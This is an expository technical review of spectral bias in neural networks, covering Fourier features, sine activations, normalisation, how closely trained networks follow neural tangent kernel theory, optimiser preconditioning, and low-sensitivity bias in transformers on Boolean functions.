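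The second derivative in Poisson's equation gives an error in cos kπx a weight of (kπ)⁴ in the squared residual, so an error at k = 36 counts about 1.7 million times as much as an equally large error at k = 1. Ordinary physics-informed networks have still been found to fail at high frequencies, because the speed of learning also depends on the kernel. The kernel of an ordinary tanh network can fall faster than any power of k, which eventually outweighs k⁴, but Fourier features slow this fall.

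### Sine activations

*Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues, 2020) also adds oscillations, but builds them into the network by replacing every activation with a sine. The first layer of this network, SIREN, computes sin(ω_0(Wx + b)), with ω_0 = 30. This layer is a Fourier feature mapping with trainable frequencies, and ω_0 sets their initial scale.

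The later layers create higher frequencies by taking sines of sines. Yüce and colleagues compare this with frequency modulation in radio. The function sin(β sin x) contains waves with 1, 3, 5 and higher odd numbers of cycles. With β = 1, the three-cycle wave has about 4% of the amplitude of the one-cycle wave, but with β = 3 it has 91%. Larger hidden weights, like a larger β, widen the range of frequencies.

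Sitzmann and colleagues therefore draw the initial weights so that the input to each hidden sine has a standard deviation of about 1, which makes the frequencies grow only slowly from layer to layer. Their network, SIREN, fitted a single image in a few hundred steps. On a video of 300 frames, it reached nearly 30 dB, about 5 dB more than a plain ReLU network.

A ReLU network with positional encoding also fitted the test image well, but only SIREN reproduced the image's first and second derivatives. This is partly because ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, whose second derivative is zero, while the derivative of a sine network is another sine network. For differential equations, accurate derivatives may matter more than the improvement in the image.

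SIREN's initialisation suits only a moderate number of layers. *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network* (2025) reports that the NTK's eigenvalues grow exponentially with depth under SIREN's original scheme. With PyTorch's default initialisation, the eigenvalues shrink to a plateau and the output becomes insensitive to the coordinates. In theory, the gradients grow by a factor of about √1.2 per layer under SIREN's scheme and shrink by a factor of √3 per layer under PyTorch's. The paper proposes initial weights that keep this factor at 1.

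A sine network still has a spectral bias, and it can fail completely if the target has little low-frequency content. In *Spectral Bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks*, Chandravamsi, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) trained a SIREN on 65,536-sample signals, each made of three waves. The network reproduced waves at 25%, 50% and 75% of the highest frequency the samples could represent, but its output stayed near zero when the waves were at 85%, 90% and 95%.

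The fixed-kernel theory can't fully explain the failure. Under this theory, each component of the error decays independently, so a network should still learn any slow waves in the target. But on a real audio clip dominated by high frequencies, SIREN also failed to learn low-frequency components well within its range. In the experiment with three fast waves, the NTK itself weakened during training.

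Chandravamsi and colleagues avoided the failure by adding random noise to the initial weights of the first two layers. They chose the amount of noise based on the target's average frequency, weighted by power. Adding random Fourier features at the input also helped. Both methods depend on matching the initial frequencies to the target, which is easy when the network stores a known signal but harder when it has to solve for an unknown one.

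Other activations make this match more flexible. The survey *Implicit Neural Representations* describes FINER, which uses sin(ω(|x| + 1)x), a function that oscillates faster further from zero. Spreading the initial biases over a wider interval puts different neurons in slower and faster parts of the function, and gives the NTK more large eigenvalues. The survey also reports that Gaussian activations, which don't oscillate, can recover fine detail. The activation seems to need a slope that varies and can be steep, so the network can respond sharply in some places and smoothly in others.

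### Normalisation

Two standard techniques, batch normalisation and layer normalisation, can also raise the small eigenvalues, without any need to choose frequencies. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values across the training batch to have mean 0 and variance 1. Layer normalisation does the same across all the neurons in a layer, separately for each input. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Towards the Spectral bias Alleviation by Normalizations in Coordinate Networks* that both techniques greatly reduce the largest eigenvalue of the NTK and the variance of the eigenvalues, while hardly changing their mean.

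A small example shows why this helps. Suppose a Gram matrix for 100 points has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 everywhere else. The constant pattern then has eigenvalue 90.1, and the other 99 patterns have eigenvalue 0.1. Reducing the off-diagonal entries to 0.1 changes these eigenvalues to 10.9 and 0.9. The mean eigenvalue is still 1, but the network now learns the 99 slower patterns nine times faster at the same step size. The largest eigenvalue λ also limits the step size η, because training becomes unstable when ηλ exceeds 2. Reducing λ from 90.1 to 10.9 allows a step size about 8.3 times larger, so the network can learn the slower patterns about 74 times faster per step.

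Networks with positional encoding learn the encoded frequencies well but can still learn others slowly. Cai and colleagues call this a "frequency-specified spectral bias" and found that normalisation reduces it too.

In *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations*, Ou and Zhuang (2025) compare several of these methods by the variance of the kernel's eigenvalues. For a two-layer network, they approximate this variance as an overall scale times a sum over pairs of inputs. Each term is a product of factors that measure the similarity of the two inputs and of their hidden activations. Fourier features make the mapped inputs less similar. Modulation, which multiplies the hidden activations by a pattern that depends on the coordinates, adds another factor below 1. In their analysis, normalisation reduces the overall scale.

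The last part of this account is less convincing as an explanation of spectral bias. Dividing every eigenvalue by 10 divides their variance by 100 but leaves the ratios between them unchanged. The network learns everything ten times more slowly, and a learning rate ten times larger would cancel the change. The result of Cai and colleagues is more informative because the variance falls while the mean stays almost constant.

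The best kernel for filling in missing pixels has unequal eigenvalues, with the largest at the frequencies that are strongest in the image. If every eigenvalue were equal, the Gram matrix would be a multiple of the identity, and training on one pixel would not affect the prediction at any other training pixel. The network would fit all frequencies at the same speed, but nothing would favour smooth transitions between neighbouring pixels.

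## How closely real networks follow the fixed-kernel theory

The fixed-kernel theory predicts that the error at frequency k decays at a rate λ_k, so the network learns low frequencies first. The theory assumes a very wide network, a kernel that stays the same during training, small steps of plain gradient descent and a squared-error loss. Practical training usually violates several of these assumptions, which can change the order in which the network learns frequencies, though some violations change only how fast it learns.

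### How wide is wide enough?

Theorems about infinite width don't say how many neurons a real network needs. The theorem that Zhu checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, does give explicit numbers. It covers networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons and fixed biases, trained by gradient flow on squared error. The neurons start as identical pairs with output weights 1 and −1, so the initial output is zero. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability

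‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² e^(−λ_0 t/2),

where ‖r‖² is the sum of the squared residuals, ‖y‖² is the sum of the squared targets, and λ_0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix for the training inputs.

The proof needs a wide network so that the kernel is close to its infinite-width value at random initialisation and stays close during training. The errors shrink only if the kernel is stable, and the kernel is stable only if the errors shrink before the weights have moved far. To avoid circular reasoning, Zhu considers the first moment at which some neuron would have moved too far, and shows that the errors shrink too quickly for that moment to arrive.

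For a 99% probability of success, the required widths are:

| Training points | Input dimensions | Width for an accurate initial kernel | Width for a stable kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 180–270 million | 2.5–5.4 × 10^15 |
| 32 | 16 | 390–900 million | 1.0–5.5 × 10^16 |

These widths are sufficient for the proof, but the theory may still hold for narrower networks. Such proofs use many inequalities, each of which can overstate the width needed. For example, Zhu estimated the width needed to keep the initial kernel matrix within 0.3 of its expected value for 32 points. A sharper bound on the variance cut the estimate from 1.7 million neurons to between 14,000 and 18,000.

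The theorem also doesn't determine the order in which a network learns frequencies. It bounds the total error using only the smallest eigenvalue, so a network could satisfy the bound while learning every frequency at the same speed.

Much narrower networks do follow the kernel's predictions for at least part of training. Basri and colleagues found learning times close to the k² law in deep networks only 256 neurons wide. In *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) used a hidden layer of 80 neurons to fit a sum of waves with 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 cycles, sampled at 100 points, with the largest amplitude on the fastest wave. Early in training, the errors in the first ten Fourier components decayed as the kernel predicts for each optimiser they tried. The pattern broke down later, which they attribute to feature learning.

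*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) reports a less favourable result from a stricter test. It checks two conditions that together guarantee fast convergence for natural gradient descent, an optimiser that uses curvature: every eigenvalue of the kernel matrix must be positive, and the parameter gradients must change very little within a set distance of the initial weights. The test used a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 16 noisy samples of a sine wave. The smallest eigenvalue rose sharply at a width of about 500, but the gradients still changed too much at a width of 10 million. In theory, the change shrinks only as the sixth root of the width, so making it ten times smaller requires a million times as many neurons.

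However, Wenger and colleagues measured the gradients after moving the weights in random directions, and training doesn't move them randomly. A network that fails the condition loses a guarantee of fast convergence, but the failure doesn't show how much its kernel changes during training.

### Lazy training and feature learning

Width is only one way to keep a kernel fixed. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the scale of the model's output matters more generally. In what they call lazy training, a tiny change in the parameters is enough to fit the data, so the gradients hardly change and the model behaves like its linearisation.

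A model with a single parameter can be lazy. Let f = α(θ² − 1), where θ starts at 1 and the target for f is 1. To reach the target, θ² must rise from 1 to 1 + 1/α. The kernel is the squared slope, 4α²θ², so it grows by the same factor, doubling when α = 1 but increasing by only 1% when α = 100. Chizat and colleagues proved that multiplying the output by a large α makes almost any smooth model lazy, provided the output starts at zero. The 1/√n factor makes wide networks lazy in the same way.

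The alternative is feature learning, in which hidden neurons change what they respond to. Chizat and colleagues used a network with three ReLU neurons to generate targets for 100-dimensional inputs, then trained networks with 50 neurons to reproduce them. Networks with small initial weights had low test error. As the initial weights grew, the error rose until it matched that of the linearised model. In a two-dimensional version, neurons with small initial weights turned towards the directions of the three neurons that generated the targets, while those with large initial weights barely moved.

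A fixed kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs treats all directions alike. Once many neurons point in a few useful directions, the kernel should have larger eigenvalues for functions of those directions, including some that vary rapidly. The network could then learn a high-frequency wave along a useful direction before a lower-frequency wave along another.

Feature learning also seems to matter for accuracy. Li and colleagues describe it as the widely believed reason for the success of neural networks, and one that NTK theory can't address. Chizat and colleagues tested widened versions of two image classifiers on CIFAR-10:

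| Network | Training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | Linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| VGG-11 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Feature learning probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the linearised networks couldn't even fit their own training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that the kernel's smallest eigenvalues are tiny compared with its largest. The linearised networks therefore still hadn't learned the slow components when training ended. Other methods that use fixed features reached 82% and 84% on the test images, so a better fixed kernel could close much of the gap.

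### When the kernel changes

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how long a network takes to acquire a useful kernel. They trained ResNet20, a small image classifier, normally on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for some number of epochs. They then linearised the network, which froze its kernel, and trained that version. Freezing the kernel at the start corresponds to the standard NTK theory.

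Three or four epochs of ordinary training cut the frozen kernel's test error to a third or less of its initial value. A kernel frozen after 30 to 90 epochs did as well as a network trained normally for all 200. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slow, steady rate.

A fixed kernel may therefore describe later training well, if it is the kernel the network has learned and not the one it started with. But Fort and colleagues measured classification errors, not frequencies, so their results don't show whether the learned kernel was better because it favoured different frequencies or different directions in the data.

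Making practical networks somewhat wider doesn't prevent these changes. Wenger and colleagues trained networks on a series of image tasks and measured how far the weights moved relative to their initial size. In a two-layer network trained on rotated MNIST digits, this movement approached zero as the width increased. But when WideResNets, a family of deep image classifiers, were trained fully on each task, it stayed large even at widths beyond those used in practice.

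Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, compared networks of width 10,000 directly with kernel regression. They generated 1,000 data points with 15-dimensional inputs, drawing the targets from a random process whose covariance was an NTK, and used two thirds of the points for training. The average test errors over 50 trials were:

| Method | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
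|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| NTK regression, with biases | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| NTK regression, without biases | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Regression with the kernel of an untrained network | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The network's error was about three times that of the matching kernel. A second layer reduced the network's error by 7%, but it hardly changed the error of the kernels with biases and slightly raised the error of the kernel without biases. Liu and colleagues conclude that the theoretical equivalence doesn't hold well in practice.

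The experiment is weaker evidence against the theory than the gap suggests. Kernel regression gives the result of training forever, while the networks trained for 3,000 or 6,000 epochs with a small learning rate. If they hadn't yet learned the components with small eigenvalues, the theory would predict a gap. The kernel formula also leaves out whatever remains of the network's random initial function after training. A comparison at the same training time, with the initial function included, would distinguish these effects from a real failure of the theory.

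### Using the kernel one moment at a time

A changing kernel can still describe training at each instant. For squared error and gradient flow, the residuals of a network of any width obey

dr/dt = −K(t) r,

where K(t) is the kernel matrix at time t. If the whole matrix grows by a common factor, as it roughly does under kernel inflation, every component decays faster and the order stays the same. If the eigenvalues change separately while the eigenvectors stay fixed, the error left in component i is e raised to minus the total of λ_i over time. The network then learns first whatever has accumulated the largest total. But if the eigenvectors rotate, error passes from one component to another, and no component has a decay rate of its own.

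In *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026) applied this approach to networks that map one function to another. The input was the forcing term of Poisson's equation at 128 grid points, and the output was the solution at the same points. Frequency here means how fast the solution varies across the grid, not how fast the network's output changes with its input. They trained several models with Adam for 12,000 steps, drawing new random forcings at each step, and computed the kernel over the last 100 steps.

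Fourier neural operators have separate weights for each wave. When the forcings were smooth, the kernel's eigenvectors in these models were close to single waves or mixtures of a few. The learning rates fell by about ten orders of magnitude from the lowest frequencies to the highest, which is the usual form of spectral bias. In the linear version, this happened because the variance of the forcing fell as 1/k⁴, so the training data contained very little high-frequency input. When the forcings had equal variance at every frequency, the linear models learned the solution accurately across the whole range.

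In an ordinary dense network, by contrast, the kernel's eigenvectors were indistinguishable from random mixtures of waves. Above the lowest frequencies, the remaining error was about the same size at every frequency and reached its final level at about the same step. When the forcings were smooth, the solution's amplitude fell with frequency k as 1/k⁴, so an error of constant size became 16 times larger relative to the solution each time the frequency doubled. A plot of relative error therefore looks like spectral bias even though the network didn't learn the higher frequencies more slowly.

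A likely reason is that nothing in a dense network's architecture indicates which of the 128 outputs are neighbours. The result doesn't contradict the calculations on the circle, because frequency there describes how the output varies with the input. It was also measured at the end of training, so it can't show what the networks learned first. But it shows that a large relative error at high frequencies isn't enough to establish that networks learn those frequencies slowly.

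### Step size

With a finite step size η, each training step multiplies a component's error by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the component's eigenvalue. As long as ηλ is below 1 for every component, those with larger eigenvalues are still learned faster. If ηλ is between 1 and 2 for some components, training overshoots on them but still converges, and the component with the largest eigenvalue can become one of the slowest.

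On the circle, the bias-free ReLU kernel has eigenvalues of 0.5 at frequency 1 and 0.158 at frequency 2. With a learning rate of η = 3.8, each step multiplies the error at frequency 1 by −0.9 and the error at frequency 2 by 0.4. After ten steps, 35% of the error remains at frequency 1 and about 0.01% at frequency 2, so the lower frequency is learned more slowly, although the kernel hasn't changed.

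Large steps can't be the only reason that early training departs from the kernel. Fort and colleagues also compared their linearised networks with ordinary networks that continued from the same point at a very low learning rate. When the switch came within the first few epochs, the ordinary networks still reached a lower error, but this advantage disappeared for later switches.

### Optimisers that boost small eigenvalues

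Many optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix P before each step, a technique called preconditioning. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the parameter gradients of the training outputs. Plain gradient descent gives the kernel matrix K = JJᵀ, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. With preconditioning, the residuals instead follow

dr/dt = −JPJᵀ r.

A suitable P can raise the small eigenvalues relative to the large ones. The Gauss–Newton method uses the inverse of JᵀJ, or a pseudo-inverse when the inverse doesn't exist. This turns every eigenvalue above a small cutoff into 1, so all those components decay at the same rate. The Levenberg–Marquardt method adds a constant μ to the diagonal of JᵀJ before inverting it, which replaces each eigenvalue λ with λ/(μ + λ). If μ is much larger than every eigenvalue, the method is almost plain gradient descent with a different step size. As μ approaches zero,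 the method becomes Gauss–Newton.

For the bias-free ReLU kernel on the circle, the methods would take the following times to learn each wave, relative to frequency 1:

| Frequency | Gradient descent | Levenberg–Marquardt, μ = 0.01 | Gauss–Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 4 | 29 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 8 | 146 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 16 | 619 | 13 | 1 |

Jiang and colleagues observed this effect in their 80-neuron network. Gauss–Newton reduced the error at nearly the same rate in all ten Fourier components, and Levenberg–Marquardt fell between Gauss–Newton and stochastic gradient descent. The benefit ended when feature learning began. They also trained physics-informed networks of width 256 on Poisson's equation in two dimensions. Adam reduced the loss faster at first, but Levenberg–Marquardt reached a lower loss by the end, and its advantage grew with the frequency of the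 solution.

These methods often generalise less well. Jiang and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. On MNIST, Levenberg–Marquardt shortened this delay but gave a lower final test accuracy than Adam. Running it for 2,000 steps, then a version of Adam for another 20,000, recovered the lost accuracy. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, a Gauss–Newton method stalled at 45% validation accuracy, while Adam reached 100%.

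The fixed-kernel theory can't easily explain why Gauss–Newton might reach a lower final accuracy than gradient descent. With a fixed kernel, both methods move the parameters only along the gradients of the training examples, so if both reach zero training error from the same starting point, they end at the same function. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Gauss–Newton methods keep the network close to the lazy regime, so it learns fewer useful features. Another possible disadvantage is that early stopping no longer filters out high-frequency noise when all components of the error decay together.

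Adam is also a form of preconditioning, but its P is diagonal, so it rescales each parameter separately. A small eigenvalue usually belongs to a combination of parameters, and separate rescaling may not correct for it. Suppose two examples have parameter gradients (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). Their kernel matrix has rows of about (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), with eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4. If the two residuals are equal in size, the loss gradient is equally large for both parameters. Adam then rescales both by the same amount, so the ratio between the eigenvalues stays at four.

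Measurements by Ainslie and colleagues suggest another limit. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size plus a tiny constant. By the end of training, the estimate had fallen below the constant for at least 93.5% of the parameters in their nonlinear models, so Adam was dividing most gradients by nearly the same number, much like plain gradient descent with a larger step. The Fourier neural operators continued to learn high frequencies slowly. This fits the earlier experiments, including those of Rahaman and colleagues, in which networks trained with Adam learned low frequencies first.

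### Losses other than squared error

A network can be lazy under losses other than squared error. Chizat and colleagues proved that over a fixed training time, a smooth model with a large enough output scale stays close to its linearisation for any loss whose gradient doesn't change too abruptly. For these losses, the kernel multiplies the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs instead of the residual.

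For two-class cross-entropy, this gradient depends on the difference between the label and the predicted probability p. A small change in the output changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. When the network is undecided, p is close to ½ for every example, so each component of the probability error decays at a rate of about λ/4, and the components decay in the same order as for squared error. As the network becomes more confident about some examples than others, p(1 − p) varies between them, which mixes the components.

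In practice, the tendency to learn low frequencies before high ones has held up well with cross-entropy, in work by Xu and colleagues and by Basri and colleagues. Losses that contain derivatives are a bigger exception because they can reverse the order, as Feng and colleagues found with Poisson's equation.

### Which predictions survive?

The theory's exact numbers are unreliable for practical networks, and relying on them can hurt performance. Wenger and colleagues tested an algorithm that learns which actions give the best rewards and uses NTK theory to set how much it explores. At widths of 100 and 1,024, it often did no better than choosing at random, because it explored so much that it hardly used what it had learned. A well-chosen constant amount of exploration worked much better.

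The rough order of learning is more robust because the eigenvalues differ so much. On the circle, the eigenvalue at frequency 1 is about 600 times the one at frequency 16. The network would still learn frequency 1 first if the kernel doubled during training or the optimiser narrowed the gap tenfold. The order of neighbouring frequencies is less certain, since their eigenvalues may differ by less than the kernel changes during training. It is reasonable to predict that networks with ordinary inputs, trained by gradient descent or Adam on a loss that doesn't include derivatives of the network's output, will learn low frequencies before much higher ones. The initial kernel is a poor predictor of exact learning times, and of final accuracy in networks that learn features.

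## Whether transformers show a bias towards low frequencies

The results so far concern inputs that vary continuously, such as an angle or a pixel's coordinates. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so the output can't oscillate between them. Researchers therefore had to redefine frequency before they could ask whether transformers have a spectral bias. Most of the theory covers only tokens with two possible values.

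### Frequency on strings of bits

If we write the two values as 1 and −1, every function of n such bits is a weighted sum of products of bits, one product for each subset of positions. These products are uncorrelated across the 2^n possible strings, just as sine waves of different whole-number frequencies are uncorrelated around a circle. The number of bits in a product is its degree, which plays the role of frequency. If we flip the bits of a string one by one from left to right, a product of degree k changes sign k times.

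With three bits, parity is the single product x_1x_2x_3, which gives 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Majority, which gives the more common value, is

½x_1 + ½x_2 + ½x_3 − ½x_1x_2x_3.

Parity therefore lies entirely at degree 3, while majority has three quarters of its squared weight at degree 1.

The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of single-bit changes that flip its output. For parity on three bits, it is always 3. For majority, it is 0 at the two unanimous strings and 2 at the other six, so the average is 1.5. Average sensitivity always equals the sum of the squared weights, each multiplied by its degree. For majority, this is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. A function with more of its squared weight on high-degree components therefore has higher average sensitivity, which is much easier to estimate than the weights because it only requires flipping bits in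 a sample of strings and checking whether the output changes.

Hahn and Rofin (2024) compare four functions of n bits in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*. For outputs other than 1 and −1, they use a quarter of the squared change in the output instead of counting flips.

| Function | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Parity | n |
| Majority | proportional to √n |
| First bit | 1 |
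| Mean of the bits | 1/n |

### Kernel limits of attention

An attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. A token's output is a weighted average of the values. To get the weights, the layer takes the inner product of the token's query with every key and divides the results by √d, where d is the dimension of the queries and keys. It then applies softmax, which turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. One set of queries, keys and values makes up a head, and most layers combine several heads.

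The usual argument for an infinite-width kernel fails for a single attention head. Widening a fully connected layer averages out the randomness of the initial weights over more neurons. But a head has only one score for each pair of tokens, however large its dimension d is, and these scores stay random as d grows when they are divided by √d. All the coordinates of the head's output share the resulting random attention weights, so they stay dependent.

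*Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) discusses two ways around this. Greg Yang had proposed dividing the scores by d rather than √d, which makes them converge to fixed values. If the queries and keys have independent initial weights, those values are all zero, and attention reduces to a plain average over the tokens. Hron and colleagues keep the √d and let the number of heads grow, so that the randomness averages out across heads.

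The resulting kernel has no closed form with softmax, but it does if the layer uses the raw scores as weights, which is called linear attention. Let S_ij be the similarity between token i of one input and token j of the other before the layer. Afterwards, the similarity between tokens a and b is

S_ab · Σ S_ij²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens. The NTK combines this with the kernel of the earlier layers, much as in the recursion for fully connected networks. On CIFAR-10, the best attention NTK reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a kernel that averages over the whole image. Hron and colleagues did not examine which functions such a kernel learns first.

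### Which functions the kernels favour

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, derive an ordering of the NTK's eigenvalues for linear attention on strings of bits. They state that the NTK depends only on the number of positions at which two strings match. Its eigenfunctions are then products of bits, and all products of the same degree, meaning the same number of bits, share one eigenvalue. The eigenvalues never increase with degree among the even degrees or among the odd degrees.

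They call this a weak spectral bias because it orders the even degrees and the odd degrees separately. For three bits, the kernel (x·x'/3)² satisfies both orderings, with eigenvalues of 1/3 at degree 0, 2/9 at degree 2 and zero at degrees 1 and 3. A network with this kernel would learn products of two bits but never the value of a single bit.

The result may also depend on unstated assumptions. Suppose each token holds two bits. In the formula by Hron and colleagues, the similarity of a token to itself is 4 if the input is (1, 1), (1, 1), but 2 if the input is (1, 1), (1, −1), even though both cases compare an input with itself, so all four bits match.

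*Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers* (Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel, 2024) starts from a different property, that each transformer block applies the same weights at every position. If the position encodings start as independent random draws, shuffling all tokens but the last in both inputs therefore leaves the infinite-width kernel unchanged. If shuffling also leaves the data distribution unchanged, functions that turn into one another under shuffling must share an eigenvalue. The eigenvalues add up to about 1, so an eigenvalue shared by m independent functions is at most about 1/m.

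For 100 shuffled bits, the mean forms a group of its own, the differences between bits form a group of 99, and one group built from products of two bits has 4,850 members. Lavie and colleagues use the covariance of the untrained network's outputs as their kernel and train with noisy gradient descent. The network then needs σ²/λ examples to learn half of a component, where λ is the component's eigenvalue and σ² is the noise variance. They expect similar results for the NTK.

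This bias towards symmetry differs from a bias towards low frequency. Shuffling doesn't change parity, so the bound places no limit on its eigenvalue, even though parity has the highest possible degree. The first bit has degree 1, but most of it belongs to the group of 99. The result also concerns the number of examples needed, not the training time.

### Transformers and LSTMs

The main experimental comparison is with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads tokens one at a time and updates a memory. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained both on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both networks became more sensitive during training, which is the closest parallel to learning low frequencies first. By the time they fitted every label, the transformers had learned less sensitive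 functions than the LSTMs.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs on 30,000 labelled strings of 40 bits. When the label was the parity of only four of the bits, transformers generalised well, while LSTMs fitted the training data but did little better than chance on new strings. When the label was the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs generalised easily and transformers struggled even to fit the training data. On the four-bit task, transformers also generalised perfectly when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong.

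A fixed kernel that treats all positions alike can't explain how transformers learned the four-bit function from as few as 2,500 examples. There are 91,390 ways to choose four positions out of 40, and such a kernel gives them all equal weight. With 2,500 examples, kernel regression can therefore recover at most about 3% of the target's variance on average, so the transformers must have learned which bits mattered.

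Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain this success. They also report exceptions to the pattern, since the two architectures performed similarly on related tasks with strings of varying length, and transformers did not consistently reach lower sensitivity on two sets of film reviews.

Vasudeva and colleagues found that transformers trained on real data were less sensitive to noise than an LSTM and two convolutional networks. They added noise to one token or image patch at a time and measured how often the prediction changed. On a dataset of paraphrases, the rate was 0.15 for an LSTM and 0.002 for a transformer. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 0.005 and 0.001 for two transformers and 0.083 for a ResNet-18. ConvMixer, which also divides images into patches but has no attention, had a rate of 0.083 too, so the patches alone don't explain the difference.

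A network can end training with low sensitivity without having learned simple functions first. When Vasudeva and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, it fitted the training data early but generalised only after about 9,800 epochs. Its sensitivity fell for much of the time in between, as the network moved from a more sensitive function that memorised the examples to a less sensitive one.

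The bias can also prevent learning when the noise is in the inputs instead of the labels. Suppose the output is 1 if three bits are all 1 and −1 otherwise, and noise flips each bit with probability ¼. Even when all three observed bits are 1, there is only a 42% chance that the original bits were all 1. The best predictor from the noisy bits therefore always outputs −1, so it has zero sensitivity. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) shows that for random functions of a few bits, the best predictor from noisy inputs is typically less sensitive than the true function. Transformers tend to settle on this simpler predictor, even where the noisy data would in principle be enough to identify the true function.

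### Sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin explain without the NTK why parity is hard for transformers. Attention averages over n tokens, so changing one token usually changes the output at other positions by only about 1/n. To flip the final answer, the network has to amplify this difference. Layer normalisation can do so because it divides by the standard deviation of a token's activations, which can be very small. But a random change to the weights is likely to increase the standard deviation and so remove the amplification.

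Their theorem applies when a network's outputs are always 1 or −1 and its weights move a small distance in a random direction. For long enough inputs, the mean squared change in the output is at least about the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with width. This holds however small the distance is, although smaller distances may require longer inputs. For parity, the bound is close to 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0. For majority, it approaches zero, so the theorem doesn't predict any fragility.

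Networks that compute parity on long inputs therefore lie in very sharp minima, where the loss rises steeply in most directions. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and found that, for parity, sharpness grew with input length. For the other three functions, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly grew. In networks trained on the parity of 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero.

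Writing out intermediate steps removes the problem. If the network outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. With these steps, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

Hahn and Rofin describe low-sensitivity bias as an analogue of spectral bias for sequences. Their argument most resembles the experiment by Rahaman and colleagues in which small changes to the weights destroyed high-frequency waves. Hahn and Rofin show that sensitive solutions are fragile, but not how fast a transformer learns each degree. They also note that the theorem covers only encoders, in which every token can attend to every other, not the decoders used in most language models.

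### Random and trained transformers

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) count the input strings for which changing any single bit leaves the output the same. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many such strings once the input is long enough. With two layers of width 65, for example, it has at least N^11 of them at length N. A random function of N bits has only one such string on average, so the result reflects a bias of the architecture.

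Parity has no such strings, so random weights almost surely fail to compute it on long inputs. The same is true of the first bit, which has degree 1, so this is not simply a bias towards low degrees. Kövér and colleagues call both functions "provably unlearnable", but the proof covers random weights, not trained ones. In their experiments, transformers reliably learned the first bit at moderate lengths but failed on parity. Low-sensitivity strings remained common after training, though the evidence for this is experimental.

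In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) add noise to every input at once and measure how much of the output is preserved. If each noisy input has correlation ρ with the original, a component of degree k keeps a fraction ρ^k of its squared weight. At ρ = 0.9, the fraction is 90% for degree 1 and 21% for degree 15.

They calculate this for single layers, then extend it to several layers using a simplified recurrence and bounds. In a random attention layer with many dimensions, each token attends almost entirely to one randomly chosen token, and noise can change which token that is, making the layer less stable than a linear one. However, the calculation omits the division by √d, which normally keeps the attention weights from becoming so extreme.

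For trained models, the evidence comes from measurements. In GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma, with 256 tokens, noise stability implied that at most 2% of the squared weight was at degree 15 or above. These are useful bounds on what the trained models compute, but they don't show the order in which the models learned it.

### Content and position

All these measures describe how the output changes when a token's content changes but its position stays the same. Frequency over position instead describes how quickly a token's effect changes as the token moves along the sequence.

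Two functions of four bits show the difference:

(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)/4 and (x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − x_4)/4.

Both have degree 1 and an average sensitivity of ¼, so a preference for low sensitivity doesn't favor either one. But the first gives every position the same weight, while the weights in the second change sign at every step, which is the fastest possible variation over position.

The kernel results don't imply a bias towards slow variation across positions either. In Vasudeva and colleagues' result, the two functions have the same eigenvalue, so a network would learn them equally fast. The symmetry used by Lavie and colleagues separates the mean from patterns whose weights add up to zero, but it doesn't separate the slowly varying patterns from the quickly varying ones.

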